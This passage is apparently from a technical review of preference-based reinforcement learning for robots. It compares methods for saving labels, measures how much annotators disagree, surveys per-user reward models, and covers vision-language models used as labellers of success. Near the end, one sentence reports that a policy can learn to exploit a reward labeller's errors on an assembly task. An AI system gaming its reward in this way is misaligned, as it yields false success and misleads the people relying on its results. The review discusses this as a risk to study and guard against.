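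Hu and colleagues demonstrated this with a point that has to cross a 10-by-10 square to reach a goal. They plotted the segments that PEBBLE selected against the region where the current policy was moving. Both random selection and selection by disagreement mostly picked segments outside that region. When they selected only from recent rollouts, the policy learned faster, even though the learned reward could differ from the true one. The learned reward discouraged detours more strictly, which helped the policy at that stage.

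The proposed remedy is to draw questions only from the newest stored rollouts and to give recent experience extra weight when updating the policy. On walking tasks, drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the full store instead made the results worse. This suggests that labels are most useful when they describe the policy's current behaviour.

Hu and colleagues measured the gains on the usual simulated benchmarks, where a program gave the labels. Running the current policy just to generate new questions would use extra experience, so they draw the questions from recent rollouts that the training loop has already stored. They also report that the policy needs less experience to learn, which could save running time on a physical robot, but they did not test it on one.

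### Getting more from each label

Other methods are designed to learn more from whatever labels they are given. The best-known examples all come from training in simulation, and none of their main reported savings includes the time needed to supervise or reset a physical robot.

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the reward model to label additional pairs. When the model predicts which segment of an unlabelled pair an annotator would prefer with a probability above a threshold, 0.99 or 0.999 depending on the task, SURF uses the prediction as the label. For every labelled pair in a training batch, it draws four unlabelled pairs and discards those below the threshold. SURF also cuts a shorter clip from each segment in a labelled pair and keeps the original label, assuming that the annotator would still make the same choice. The extra pairs come from stored rollouts, so no new rollouts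 are needed.

With a few hundred labels from a simulated teacher, SURF reached a success rate of about 100% on a difficult arm task, compared with about 50% for PEBBLE. But SURF also uses its reward model's confident predictions as labels, and these can be wrong, in which case training reinforces the mistake. It also assumes that cropping two clips doesn't change which one is preferred. That seems riskier with people, who may have chosen a clip because of one moment that cropping removes.

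SURF's advantage looks less secure in later comparisons. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2023), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared it with PEBBLE on the running Cheetah task. With 50 labels, SURF reached 0.55 of the return achieved by training on the benchmark's own reward, while PEBBLE reached 0.35. With 500 labels, PEBBLE did better, reaching 0.86 to SURF's 0.56.

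Hejna and Sadigh reduce the number of labels a new task needs by pretraining the reward model on earlier tasks. They use an algorithm called MAML to look for weights that work well after a few training steps on a new task's labels, whereas ordinary pretraining would look for weights that work well on the earlier tasks. Whenever the annotator adds labels, they reset the reward model to the pretrained weights and adapt it again using all the labels so far.

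On six Meta-World tasks, this method generally matched PEBBLE with a twentieth of the labels. On the hardest task, sweeping an object into a hole, it used 2,500 labels instead of 50,000. A simulated teacher gave those labels, and these counts exclude the 1.5 million used in pretraining, which covered 10 earlier tasks in 25 variations each, with 6,000 labelled pairs per variation. A program can produce the pretraining labels without human time if the earlier tasks have reward formulas, but people would need about 1,700 hours at 4 seconds per label. At 47,500 labels saved per new task, it would take 32 tasks as demanding as the sweeping one to save more labels than pretraining used.

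Hejna and Sadigh also tested the method with four users, each giving 48 labels per policy. All four got better results from it than from PEBBLE on a simulated reaching task. This is good evidence of an advantage with few labels, but it does not confirm the factor of 20, because nobody gave PEBBLE twenty times as many human labels. On the arm tasks, the user also found the questions easier to answer, probably because the pretrained reward led the arm to touch objects sooner and made the clips easier to tell apart. Performance began to fall when a user's choices matched the benchmark reward on less than 75% of pairs. In the crowd study described earlier, the majority vote did no better than 75% in the first round, though the tasks were different.

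REED, a 2023 method from Metcalf and colleagues, also uses steps that nobody has labelled. Fifty labels on pairs of 50-step segments cover at most 5,000 steps, a small part of the robot's experience. REED therefore also trains part of the reward network to predict a compressed description of the next situation from the current situation and action. This training needs no labels, so it can use every stored step. The network learns to represent actions with similar outcomes similarly, so a label about one action also affects the predicted reward for others like it.

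Metcalf and colleagues say REED with 50 labels performs as well as existing methods with 500 on three walking and running tasks, but their detailed results are more mixed. The table shows each policy's return as a fraction of the benchmark-reward return, averaged over training. Each row gives the better of two REED versions.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | REED, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
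| Two-legged walking | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Four-legged walking | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Cheetah running | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

REED performs far better than PEBBLE with the same small number of labels, but it fully makes up for having 450 fewer labels only on the four-legged robot. On two arm tasks, one version of REED failed to learn at all. With 2,500 labels, the other version raised the score from 0.37 to 0.49 for pressing a button and from 0.15 to 0.21 for sweeping. REED therefore reduces labeling least on the tasks that need the most labels. All the labels came from simulated teachers, some of which were programmed to make mistakes.

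Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR* (2025), address a problem that gets worse as labels become scarce. The standard loss always falls a little further when the reward model widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected segment. With only 100 labels, the model can drive those gaps very high and become far too confident about the few pairs it has seen. STAR changes the training target for the preferred segment from 1 to 1 − ε. The loss is then lowest at a finite gap,

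R(preferred) − R(rejected) = ln((1 − ε) / ε),

which is about 2.9 for the value they use, ε = 0.05. A wider gap now increases the loss. STAR also makes a cautious estimate of future reward, using only actions that appear in the stored rollouts, and penalises the policy for straying far from what that estimate supports. On the Cheetah, this reduced the overestimation of future reward to 7%, compared with 25% and 32% for two earlier methods.

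With 100 to 4,000 labels from a simulated teacher, STAR averaged 94% of the score of ordinary reinforcement learning on six tasks, while the next best method averaged 70%. Bai and colleagues report this as a 34.8% improvement, which refers to the higher score from the same number of labels, not to a reduction in the labels needed.

STAR was also trained on the recorded human labels from the Preference Transformer study, with a reported gain of 29.7%. But its lead over the strongest competitor, a method called DTR, was only about 4% overall, with scores of 58.7 against 55.9 on the maze tasks and 91.5 against 88.7 on walking and hopping. On four arm tasks, STAR succeeded 77.0% of the time, slightly less than another method's 79.3%. These offline tests differ from the online ones in more than the source of the labels, so the smaller lead may have other causes. Still, they are the only tests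 that compare STAR with other methods on human labels.

Bai and colleagues also used 50 human labels per skill to teach simulated robots to march, prowl, do a backflip and jump high. At 4 seconds each, 50 comparisons take a little over three minutes to judge. However, the evidence that the skills worked is video, as it was for the earlier backflips. All of their experiments ran in simulation, and they call learning directly on physical robots a key next step.

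## How much do annotators disagree, and what does it do to the robot?

How much annotators disagree depends heavily on the question. Two people checking whether a robot finished its task give the same answer about 95% of the time, but when people choose how a companion robot should behave, the most popular option gets only about half the votes. People also contradict themselves, and in one study of robot-arm clips they changed their answer on about a fifth of repeated pairs. Standard preference-based training merges annotators' labels into one reward, and the policy then follows the majority. Newer methods learn several rewards instead, but the main results for robots come from simulated users.

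### Inconsistency, ambiguity and taste

Suppose a robot arm hands someone a cup, quickly in clip A and slowly in clip B. An annotator who barely cares about the difference may pick A one day and B the next. If this inconsistency is random, more labels will average it out. Two annotators may also disagree because one takes "better" to mean faster and the other takes it to mean less likely to spill. A clearer question would help with this ambiguity. Or both may understand the question, but one wants a faster robot. Neither more labels nor a clearer question will remove that difference in taste.

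Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper about language models, that developers should work out which of these they face before combining any labels. Asking an annotator the same question twice exposes inconsistency but not ambiguity, since someone who always takes "better" to mean "faster" will answer the same way both times. They also show that inconsistency does not always average out. In their analysis of ratings of harmful prompts, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

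### How often people contradict themselves

*FARPLS* (2024) measured how often people repeated their own choices when comparing clips of a robot arm picking up and placing objects. Each of 42 people labelled 105 pairs of clips and saw 10 of the pairs a second time. Half used an ordinary side-by-side display and repeated their choice 79% of the time. The other half used an interface that highlighted collisions and other key moments, showed how unusual each movement was, and suggested a break to people whose answers had become inconsistent. This group repeated their choice 89% of the time but took 39% longer.

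These figures give a rough error rate if we assume that a person has a true preference for every pair and reports the opposite with probability e. Two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e². A match rate of 0.79 gives an e of about 0.12, and 0.89 gives about 0.06. The 10% mistake rate in B-Pref is therefore a reasonable size, although people probably contradict themselves mostly on close pairs.

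Annotators also overlook physical factors. Of the 21 who used the ordinary display, 18 did not consider power use and 14 did not consider contact force, yet they were not significantly less confident than the other group. A reward model trained on their labels would learn little about contact force, which matters much more on a physical arm than in a video.

People's judgements also depend on how they view the robot. de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, had 31 people judge 25 pairs of routes driven by a simulated robot. Each person saw the same pairs in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a first-person video. Between any two displays, people gave the same answer only 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Part of the mismatch must be ordinary inconsistency, which the study could not measure because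 nobody judged a pair twice in the same display. But the answers also shifted in a consistent direction, with people favouring shorter, straighter routes on a screen than in virtual reality.

The researchers then trained a policy on the labels from each display. The virtual-reality policy's closest distance to the person in the room averaged 1.33 metres, compared with 1.20 metres for the policy trained on views from above. The first-person policy took 11.0 seconds to reach the goal, while the others took 9.6 and 9.7. The same people had judged the same pairs on each display, so these differences come from the display, inconsistent judgments or chance in training. The researchers report only one policy per display, so chance is hard to rule out.

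Standards may also drift during training. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used data from 50 people who continuously scored a simulated agent for five or ten minutes per task. The same person gave similar clips very different scores. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration early on and expect results later, but their plots colour the clips by score, not time, so they show inconsistency more clearly than drift. To address this, *Pref-GUIDE* compares only scores given within the same five-second window. Each window holds ten scored clips, which makes 45 pairs, and a difference of less than 5% of the scale counts as a tie.

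The *FARPLS* and virtual-reality studies each took a single session of two hours or less, so they cannot show whether people would give the same answers on another day.

### How often people disagree with one another

Few studies measure how much annotators agree about robot behaviour, and many of those use simulated clips. Agreement is highest when annotators apply a fixed rule. In *PROVE* (2026), two annotators agreed on whether a robot had completed its task in 95.4% of 1,000 rollouts. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored robot runs from 1 to 10, with instructions to consider task completion first in unclear cases, then smoothness, collisions and efficiency. The reliability of a single expert's score was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. *BOT-Scale* (2026) found a single-rater correlation of 0.82 for eight people scoring simulated clips from 1 to 5.

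In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators compared 200 pairs of clips from a simulated benchmark on smoothness, task completion and control of force. They were unanimous on 78.5% of the pairs. Because they chose between two options, they split two to one on the rest, so one of the three possible pairings of annotators agreed each time. On average, two annotators therefore agreed on about 86% of pairs (78.5% + 21.5%/3). High figures like these partly reflect how different the clips are, because almost everyone can tell a success from a failure.

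However, 67 of the 200 pairs compared a success with a failure. If the annotators were unanimous on all of those, they were unanimous on only 90 of the other 133, and two annotators agreed on about 78% of those 133. In *FARPLS*, people agreed with themselves at almost the same rate, 79%. The tasks and the people were different, but the similar rates suggest that much of the disagreement over manipulation clips could be inconsistency instead of taste. Agreement is in a similar range among people labeling language-model output. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites 72.6% agreement between screened annotators on one task.

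Evaluators' preferences can also reflect more than how far each robot got in a task. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators watched physical robots, scored their partial success and said which policy they preferred. The preference did not match the scores in 11% of comparisons. In one case, both policies finished the task, but the evaluator preferred the one that did it on the first try.

*A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021) measured how well people agreed with themselves and with one another when scoring clips of a simulated robot moving through a room with people in it. It used a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On whether the robot avoided disturbing anyone, four people agreed with their own earlier scores at 0.81 to 0.88. Three of them agreed with one another almost as well, at 0.75 to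 0.85. The fourth agreed with the others at only 0.56 to 0.63, despite a self-agreement of 0.81. This person was too consistent for carelessness to explain the gap, and either read the question differently or had a different idea of what is disturbing.

In another question, annotators judged whether the robot was moving towards its goal efficiently and without disturbing anyone. Self-agreement fell to between 0.71 and 0.76. The three annotators who had agreed well before agreed with one another at 0.68 to 0.74, nearly as well as with themselves. Most of their remaining disagreement could therefore come from each annotator weighing the two criteria differently each time. Asking about each criterion separately, as Torne and colleagues do, would avoid this.

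Differing tastes should be clearest in social behaviour, where several actions are reasonable. For *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people what a companion robot should do in household situations described in text, with about ten options for each situation. Across 210 situations, the most popular option received 51.5% of first choices on average. But each person also saw one question twice, and 56 of the 99 people with a usable record changed their first choice.

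People gave the same answer to a repeated question 43% of the time. Two random people would match roughly 27% to 52% of the time, because the chance of a match is at least the square of the most popular option's share and at most the share itself. People may therefore have agreed with themselves no more often than with a stranger. One repeated question per person is too little to settle this, but the result does mean that a wide spread of answers is not proof of stable differences in taste.

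Annotators' first choices can also exaggerate how much they disagree. In one situation, the robot has a low battery and a task in about 25 minutes. Of 17 people, 14 thought it appropriate for the robot to go and charge, and 12 thought it appropriate to keep the user quiet company. Charging received 11 of the 16 valid first choices, and quiet company received only one. Most of them would accept a robot that goes to charge, including some who would have chosen something else.

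### What pooling does to the policy

The Bradley-Terry formula takes no account of who gave a label. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer a fast arm and 40% always prefer a slow one, and all of them give the same number of labels. Write g for R(fast) − R(slow), and σ for the logistic function. The average loss is

−0.6 ln σ(g) − 0.4 ln(1 − σ(g)),

which is lowest when σ(g) = 0.6, so g = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

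The reward model correctly predicts that a random annotator will pick the fast arm 60% of the time. But the policy maximises the reward, so it moves fast every time and for everyone. With a 95–5 split, the reward gap would be 2.94 and the policy would be the same.

The size of the gap matters only if moving fast has a drawback. Suppose it also spills some water, which lowers the reward by 1. The policy then moves slowly under the 60–40 split, because the gap of 0.41 is less than 1, but still moves fast under the 95–5 split.

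A gap of 0.41 would also result if everyone preferred the fast arm but gave the wrong answer 40% of the time, and a fast arm would then be right for everyone. The software has to record who gave each label to distinguish these careless annotators from a divided group, because some people in a divided group choose the slow arm every time, while each careless annotator chooses the fast arm about 60% of the time.

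Pooling also gives more weight to people who provide more labels. If 60 people who prefer the fast arm give 10 labels each and 40 who prefer the slow arm give 20 each, slow wins 800 of the 1,400 labels and everyone gets a slow robot. Pooling also ignores compromises. Suppose everyone ranks a medium speed second and gives the same number of labels. Medium beats slow by 60 to 40 but loses to fast by 60 to 40, so the policy still moves fast.

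Mixed labels may already be causing problems. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used labels from a crowd to test a method for choosing informative questions. On a pen-handling task and a maze task, the method did much worse than choosing questions at random. The researchers suspect that the labels mix several preferences, which the method cannot represent because it was designed for a single annotator.

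Some disagreement can be removed before training. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) admitted only people who got at least 8 of 10 test pairs right, a score that random guessing between two options would reach about 5% of the time. This kind of quiz works when there is a right answer, but if fast and slow are both acceptable, it would exclude people whose taste differs from the researchers'. Researchers can also show annotators what the robot can do, so that everyone judges clips with similar expectations. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, a single video shifted people's choices.

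### One reward from a hundred annotators

An early attempt to learn from a varied crowd kept the single reward and made it harder for contradictory labels to disturb. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, added two components to PEBBLE. In their reward model, an encoder first turns each time step into a bell curve over some hidden variables, and a decoder then turns a sample from that curve into a reward. A penalty pulls every curve towards the same standard one. The training loss is

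100 × (distance from the standard curve) + (the usual preference loss).

Such a heavy penalty keeps the rewards in a narrow range, so a few conflicting labels cannot change them much. The other component combines several reward models and gives more weight to those whose curves are further from the standard one. The reasoning is that a model with no information about a situation would output the standard curve.

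Xue and colleagues report that this largely restored PEBBLE's performance on walking, running and arm tasks when 100 simulated annotators supplied the labels. But all 100 annotators worked from the same benchmark reward and differed only in the kinds of imperfection that B-Pref simulates, such as making mistakes up to 20% of the time. The experiment therefore tested inconsistent labelling rather than disagreement about how the robot should behave. If annotators did want different behaviours, the method would still produce a single robot for all of them.

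*Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) also looks for minority groups among users. It assumes that most users share one reward, estimates each user's reliability without knowing the right answers, and tries to distinguish users who follow a different reward from those who are merely careless.

### Sorting users into groups

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents PREC, a method that learns one reward and one policy per group of users. The team is different from the one behind Preference Transformer. Whoever deploys the robots chooses the number of groups, which limits how many policies need approval. Users label single 50-step segments as good or bad instead of comparing clips.

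1. **Learn a shared encoder.** A network trains on everyone's recorded movements, without the labels, to predict how the robot's situation will change after each action. PREC then freezes the part of the network that summarises the situation and action. Since this step ignores the labels, mistakes in them cannot affect it.
2. **Set up one reward per group.** Each group gets a small network that turns the encoder's summary into a reward. The predicted probability that a user calls a segment good is σ(average reward over the segment).
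3. **Assign users.** For each user and group, PREC multiplies the probabilities that the group's reward gives to all of that user's labels, and by default puts the user in the group with the highest product.
4. **Refit the rewards.** Each group's reward trains on the labels again, with full weight on those from its own members. PREC repeats the assignment and refitting eight times.
5. **Train the policies.** Each group's reward scores the same pool of recordings, and an offline algorithm trains one policy per group.

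Multiplying the probabilities combines many weak clues. If one group's reward gives each of a user's labels a probability of 0.6 and another's gives 0.5, a single label favors the first group by a factor of only 1.2. After 50 labels, the factor is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,000.

The "leak" in step 4 means that labels from users outside the group also count, with a weight of 0.05. Suppose 30 users give 50 labels each and one group has only two members. Without the leak, that group's reward would train on just 100 labels and could easily overfit, which would distort the next round of assignments. With the leak, the other 1,400 labels add the equivalent of 70 more, or 41% of the total weight, which makes the reward more stable. In a group of 15, outsiders would supply only about 5% of the weight, so the leak would have little effect. A weight of 1 would make every group train on the same data.

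Kim and colleagues prove that, if the groups' prior probabilities stay fixed, repeating steps 3 and 4 never lowers a particular measure of fit, so that measure converges. PREC could still settle on the wrong groups.

The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 simulated users. Each user cared about three qualities, such as stability, energy use and a regular gait, but weighted them differently. The researchers used a silhouette score to measure how well the groups matched the users' true weights. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when members of a group resemble one another more than the nearest other group. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative scored 0.62. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative scored 0.27, even though the alternative had access to the three true qualities.

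To evaluate the policies, they scored each user's satisfaction from 0 to 1 and calculated the average, the geometric mean and the average for the least satisfied 30%. Without label noise, PREC with three or five groups did best on all three measures for every robot. The advantage largely remained when they altered 16% or 28% of the labels. The table shows the effect of the leak, averaged over runs with two, three and five groups.

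| Robot | Average user, no leak | Average user, with leak | Least satisfied 30%, no leak | Least satisfied 30%, with leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.565 | 0.574 |
| Ant | 0.436 | 0.468 | 0.146 | 0.165 |
| Hopper | 0.747 | 0.766 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| Walker2d | 0.551 | 0.577 | 0.364 | 0.481 |

The leak helps most on Walker2d, particularly for the least satisfied users. Its benefit depends on the shared encoder. On Hopper, adding the leak without the encoder lowered the average from 0.680 to 0.643. On Ant, the least satisfied users remain poorly served either way.

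These simulated users are much simpler than real people. They differ only in how they weight three known qualities, and the same formula produces their labels and scores the result. Real users might not fall into clear groups, or might differ over something the researchers didn't think to measure.

### One reward per person

The alternative is to give every user their own reward. The simplest way is to train a separate reward model on each person's labels. Two other methods, IdEmb and VPL, share most of the network across users. IdEmb learns a short list of numbers for each user and feeds it into a shared reward model along with the robot's situation and action. VPL infers a similar list from the user's labels, with a penalty that keeps it close to a standard distribution. In principle, VPL can therefore serve a new user after a few labels, whereas IdEmb first has to learn a new list.

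In Kim and colleagues' tests, all three did worse overall than PREC with 50 or 100 labels per user. The researchers had to rebuild IdEmb and VPL to use good-or-bad labels on robot movements, so the original versions might compare differently. But on Hopper, separate models improved steadily with more labels and had the highest average satisfaction at 500 labels per user. Giving that many labels would take each user about half an hour instead of a few minutes.

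Ji and Chen also train a reward model for each person, using feedback from real people, but they then combine the models' preferences by vote and train a single reward on the results. In simulated games, this reward sometimes worked better than one written by experts. Voting reduces the effect of careless individuals, but a minority with different tastes is still outvoted.

A questionnaire might reduce the number of labels needed. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models profiles of ten people, covering traits such as personality and trust in robots. The models then predicted which robot actions each person would choose in 1,800 scenes. The profiles improved every model's predictions, by 2 to 17 points out of 100. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers tried ten versions of the profile for each person and model and reported the best. They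 had also picked the ten people from a pool of twenty because their questionnaire answers differed most from one another.

Kim and colleagues leave real users and physical robots to future work. Research on physical robots has so far done little to address this. Merk and colleagues' drone, for example, learned from one person's 1,000 labels, so the study can't show whether anyone else would have preferred the same flying style. Measuring how much a second person disagrees would take little effort, since relabelling the same clips requires no further drone training or flights.

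## Can AI models supply the labels?

AI models can judge from video whether a robot has finished a simple, visible task, and their judgements are accurate enough to train a physical arm. In one direct comparison, an arm reached 50% and 80% success on two tasks when trained on an AI model's scores, and 75% and 90% when trained on a person's judgements. AI labels are much less reliable when success depends on contact between small parts, and most of the models do not judge how the robot moved. A person therefore has to check the AI labeller, and for a single task this can take more human judgements than labelling by hand.

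### Asking a model to compare

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. The simplest way to replace an annotator is to give such a model a task description and two behaviours and ask which behaviour is better. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) did this with general-purpose models such as Gemini and GPT-4 Vision. For each label, it used one prompt to get a description of how well each of two images achieves the goal, and a second to turn that description into a preference. The reward model and policy are then trained as usual.

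A single image can show that a door is open, but not whether the arm slammed it. The method also needs many labels. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) reran it with 20,000 labels at about 5 seconds per query, which is no faster than a person. The queries would take about 28 hours one after another, but no person has to answer them.

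Smaller models can be badly biased by the order of the images. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) presented every pair in both orders, so an unbiased model would choose the second image about half the time. On four Meta-World tasks, the models chose the second image at least 80% of the time. Such a model can give consistent answers on at most 40% of pairs, and its accuracy cannot exceed about 70%. Asking in both orders and dropping pairs with contradictory answers would remove this bias, but it would double the queries and discard most pairs.

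In *PRIMT* (2025), AI labels generally agreed more with human experts when the two behaviours being compared were easier to tell apart by eye. AI labellers therefore seem to be less reliable on the same close pairs that people find hard to judge.

### Using one reward model for many robots

The other approach uses one model to score video of any robot against any written instruction. The model is usually trained on data from many robots first. Three such systems appeared in early 2026.

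In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to grade videos of whole rollouts from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot, nearly all of them successful. To obtain failures, they kept the video and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Adding real rollouts from RoboArena brought the training set to 45,072 examples.

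On 2,831 test examples checked by people, the larger model, RoboReward-8B, was off by 0.67 points on average, slightly better than the best general-purpose model tested, GPT-5 mini, at 0.69. Always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2 if all five grades were equally common. Without the manufactured failures, the smaller model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, used an existing vision-language model with no further training. The prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether this is true. The reward after t frames is

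r_t = log P("True" | first t frames, instruction).

The model doesn't have to write down a percentage, a task open models do poorly. At the end of successful videos, the reward r averaged −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one, or typical probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. The reward therefore depends on the task, but 50% would be a poor threshold for judging success.

TOPReward, using an 8-billion-parameter model, scored a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one about 94% of the time, in a test on 150 successes and 129 failures. The result depends heavily on prompt format, and the usual chat formatting can make it much worse.

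Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, assembled over a million videos from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failures. Their model estimates progress and success at every frame, and predicts which of two videos shows the task done better. The software creates the training pairs without hand labelling. It pairs a demonstration with a failed attempt, a video of the right task with one of another task, or a normal video with one that runs partly backwards.

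These comparisons helped a great deal. Liang and colleagues tested how well each model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in 976 new videos from three institutions. They scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A model trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and then adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64, or about 82% of pairs in the right order if there were no ties. RoboReward-8B scored 0.47.

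TOPReward scored only 0.13 in this test. The two papers also disagree about how steadily its reward rises during successful videos. Liang and colleagues report a correlation with time of about 0.4, while Chen, Harrison and colleagues report 0.87 to 0.94 with a model of the same family and size. The papers used different videos and types of correlation, and prompt formatting may explain part of the gap. This correlation is a weak test because a reward that only tracked elapsed time would score a perfect 1.

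### Results on physical robots

RoboReward and Robometer have both supplied the reward for reinforcement learning on a physical arm. The experiments used DSRL, which improves a pretrained policy by learning which random inputs to feed it. The Robometer experiments started from π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The table gives success rates over 20 trials. The first two rows use RoboReward-8B and the last two use RoboReward-4B.

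| Task | Before training | Person's rewards | RoboReward | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm, move a toy onto a towel | 5% | 75% | 50% | 10% | – |
| WidowX arm, open a drawer | 10% | 90% | 80% | 45% | – |
| Franka arm, one-stage task | 20% | – | 55% | – | 85% |
| Franka arm, two-stage task | 20% | – | 20% | – | 70% |

The gaps between RoboReward and the person are five and two successes out of 20, so chance could account for much of them, but the gain over the starting policy is too large to be explained that way. On the Franka arm, RoboReward often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object, which ended the rollout early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer's one-stage run took at most 45 minutes, and people only had to reset the scene. Liang and colleagues did not test human rewards, so their result does not show how much better a person's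 labels would have been.

The robot test of TOPReward was imitation learning, not reinforcement learning. Chen, Harrison and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks on a low-cost SO-100 arm and gave each step the weight

min(exp(0.2 × increase in r), 2).

A step that raised r by 1 counted 1.22 times as much as one that left it unchanged. Over ten trials on each of six tasks, with credit for partial success, the total score rose from 28.7 to 40.7 out of 60. Every task improved, by 0.7 to 3 points out of ten.

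### How accurate are the labellers now?

Developers keep releasing general reward models, including *TrustRoboReward* (2026), *Dream2Reward* (2026) and *Event2Reward* (2026). Two tests from autumn 2026 are more informative about accuracy because they cover many models and several sources of video. Both use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50%.

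*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%. RoboReward-8B scored 62%, and every specialist model that could be compared directly with its base model did worse than the base model. RoboReward's advantage on its own benchmark therefore did not carry over to other people's videos, although the switch from five grades to pass or fail may have lowered its accuracy somewhat.

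In *RoboJev*, Josef Chen (2026), who is not one of TOPReward's developers, tested newer models and trained an open model, RoboJev-27B, to judge success from ten video frames. The table gives balanced accuracy on 268 attempts by SO-101 arms, a type of robot in RoboJev-27B's training data, and on 459 attempts from labs and robots not in that data.

| Model | SO-101 arms | Other labs and robots |
|---|---|---|
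| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| RoboJev's base model | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Robometer-4B | 67.7% | 59.8% |

The GPT and Claude models saw only four frames, so the comparison slightly favours RoboJev. Chen did not train these models on SO-101 videos, yet their scores fall just as steeply in the second column, so those clips must be harder to judge for reasons besides unfamiliarity. The first two rows give clearer evidence about unfamiliar robots, because they show that specialised training added 7 points on the familiar arm and nothing elsewhere. Robometer's low scores are partly due to a poorly placed threshold, since the model ranked successes above failures 82% of the time on the other labs' videos.

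When a labeller is 78% accurate, most of the rollouts it marks as successes can be failures, because an untrained policy rarely succeeds. Suppose the policy succeeds in 5 of 100 rollouts and the labeller is right 78% of the time on both successes and failures. It marks about 4 of the 5 successes and 21 of the 95 failures as successes, so about five in six of those labels are false. At 95% accuracy, half would still be false. A policy can learn to exploit such errors, as *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports for an assembly task. Navasardyan and colleagues also found a tendency to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous, which would make the problem worse.

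### Using people only for the uncertain cases

Ghosh and colleagues' method, ROVED, gets most labels from a fast model and the rest from an oracle, a source whose labels it treats as correct. The fast model turns an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers that are similar when the image matches the sentence. To compare two video segments, ROVED adds up the similarity between the task description and each frame in a segment, then labels the segment with the larger total as better. This takes less than 0.009 seconds.

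ROVED compares each label with the reward model's prediction to decide which labels to trust. It measures the mismatch as −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gives to the label.

- When the mismatch is small, ROVED keeps the label.
- When it exceeds 3 ln 10, meaning that P is below 0.001, ROVED reverses the label.
- Between the two thresholds, the pair may go to the oracle, up to a quarter of each batch of 128.

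The oracle's answers train the reward model and a few extra layers on top of the cheap model, so its labels improve too. When the answers trained only the reward model, success rates rose at first and then fell.

On eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer oracle labels. It needed 75% to 90% fewer when it started from a model already adapted to a related task, such as opening a door before opening a drawer. In the best case, it needed 2,500 labels instead of 25,000. At 4 seconds per label, that is 2.8 hours of human time instead of 28. These figures exclude the labels used for the earlier task.

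Those hours are hypothetical, because Ghosh and colleagues report no human annotators and no physical robot. On some tasks the oracle was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ROVED halved the number of queries. The savings could be smaller with people, because ROVED sends the oracle pairs for which its models' predictions are uncertain, and Hejna and Sadigh found that pairs chosen for model disagreement often look identical to a person.

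### Contact, force and manner

Models did worst on FailBench's assembly tasks, where none exceeded 60% accuracy. In these tasks, a peg may stop just short of its hole or a gripper may close without holding anything, and the detail that distinguishes success from failure can occupy a few dozen pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore had a model find the relevant region and crop the video to it. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's overall accuracy by 2.3 points, but its accuracy on assembly only rose from 57% to 59%.

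Newer models may do better. On two SO-101 tasks, unclipping a cable and putting a ring on a peg, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both reached 96% in Chen's test. FailBench did not include either model, so its 60% ceiling may be out of date.

Better vision will not help with forces that have no visible effect. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer cannot detect contact force or an unstable grip until something visibly goes wrong. A robot that presses too hard on a glass looks the same as one that presses gently, until the glass breaks. Touch sensors could supply this information. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists one recent system, TaRL, that learns rewards from tactile demonstrations.

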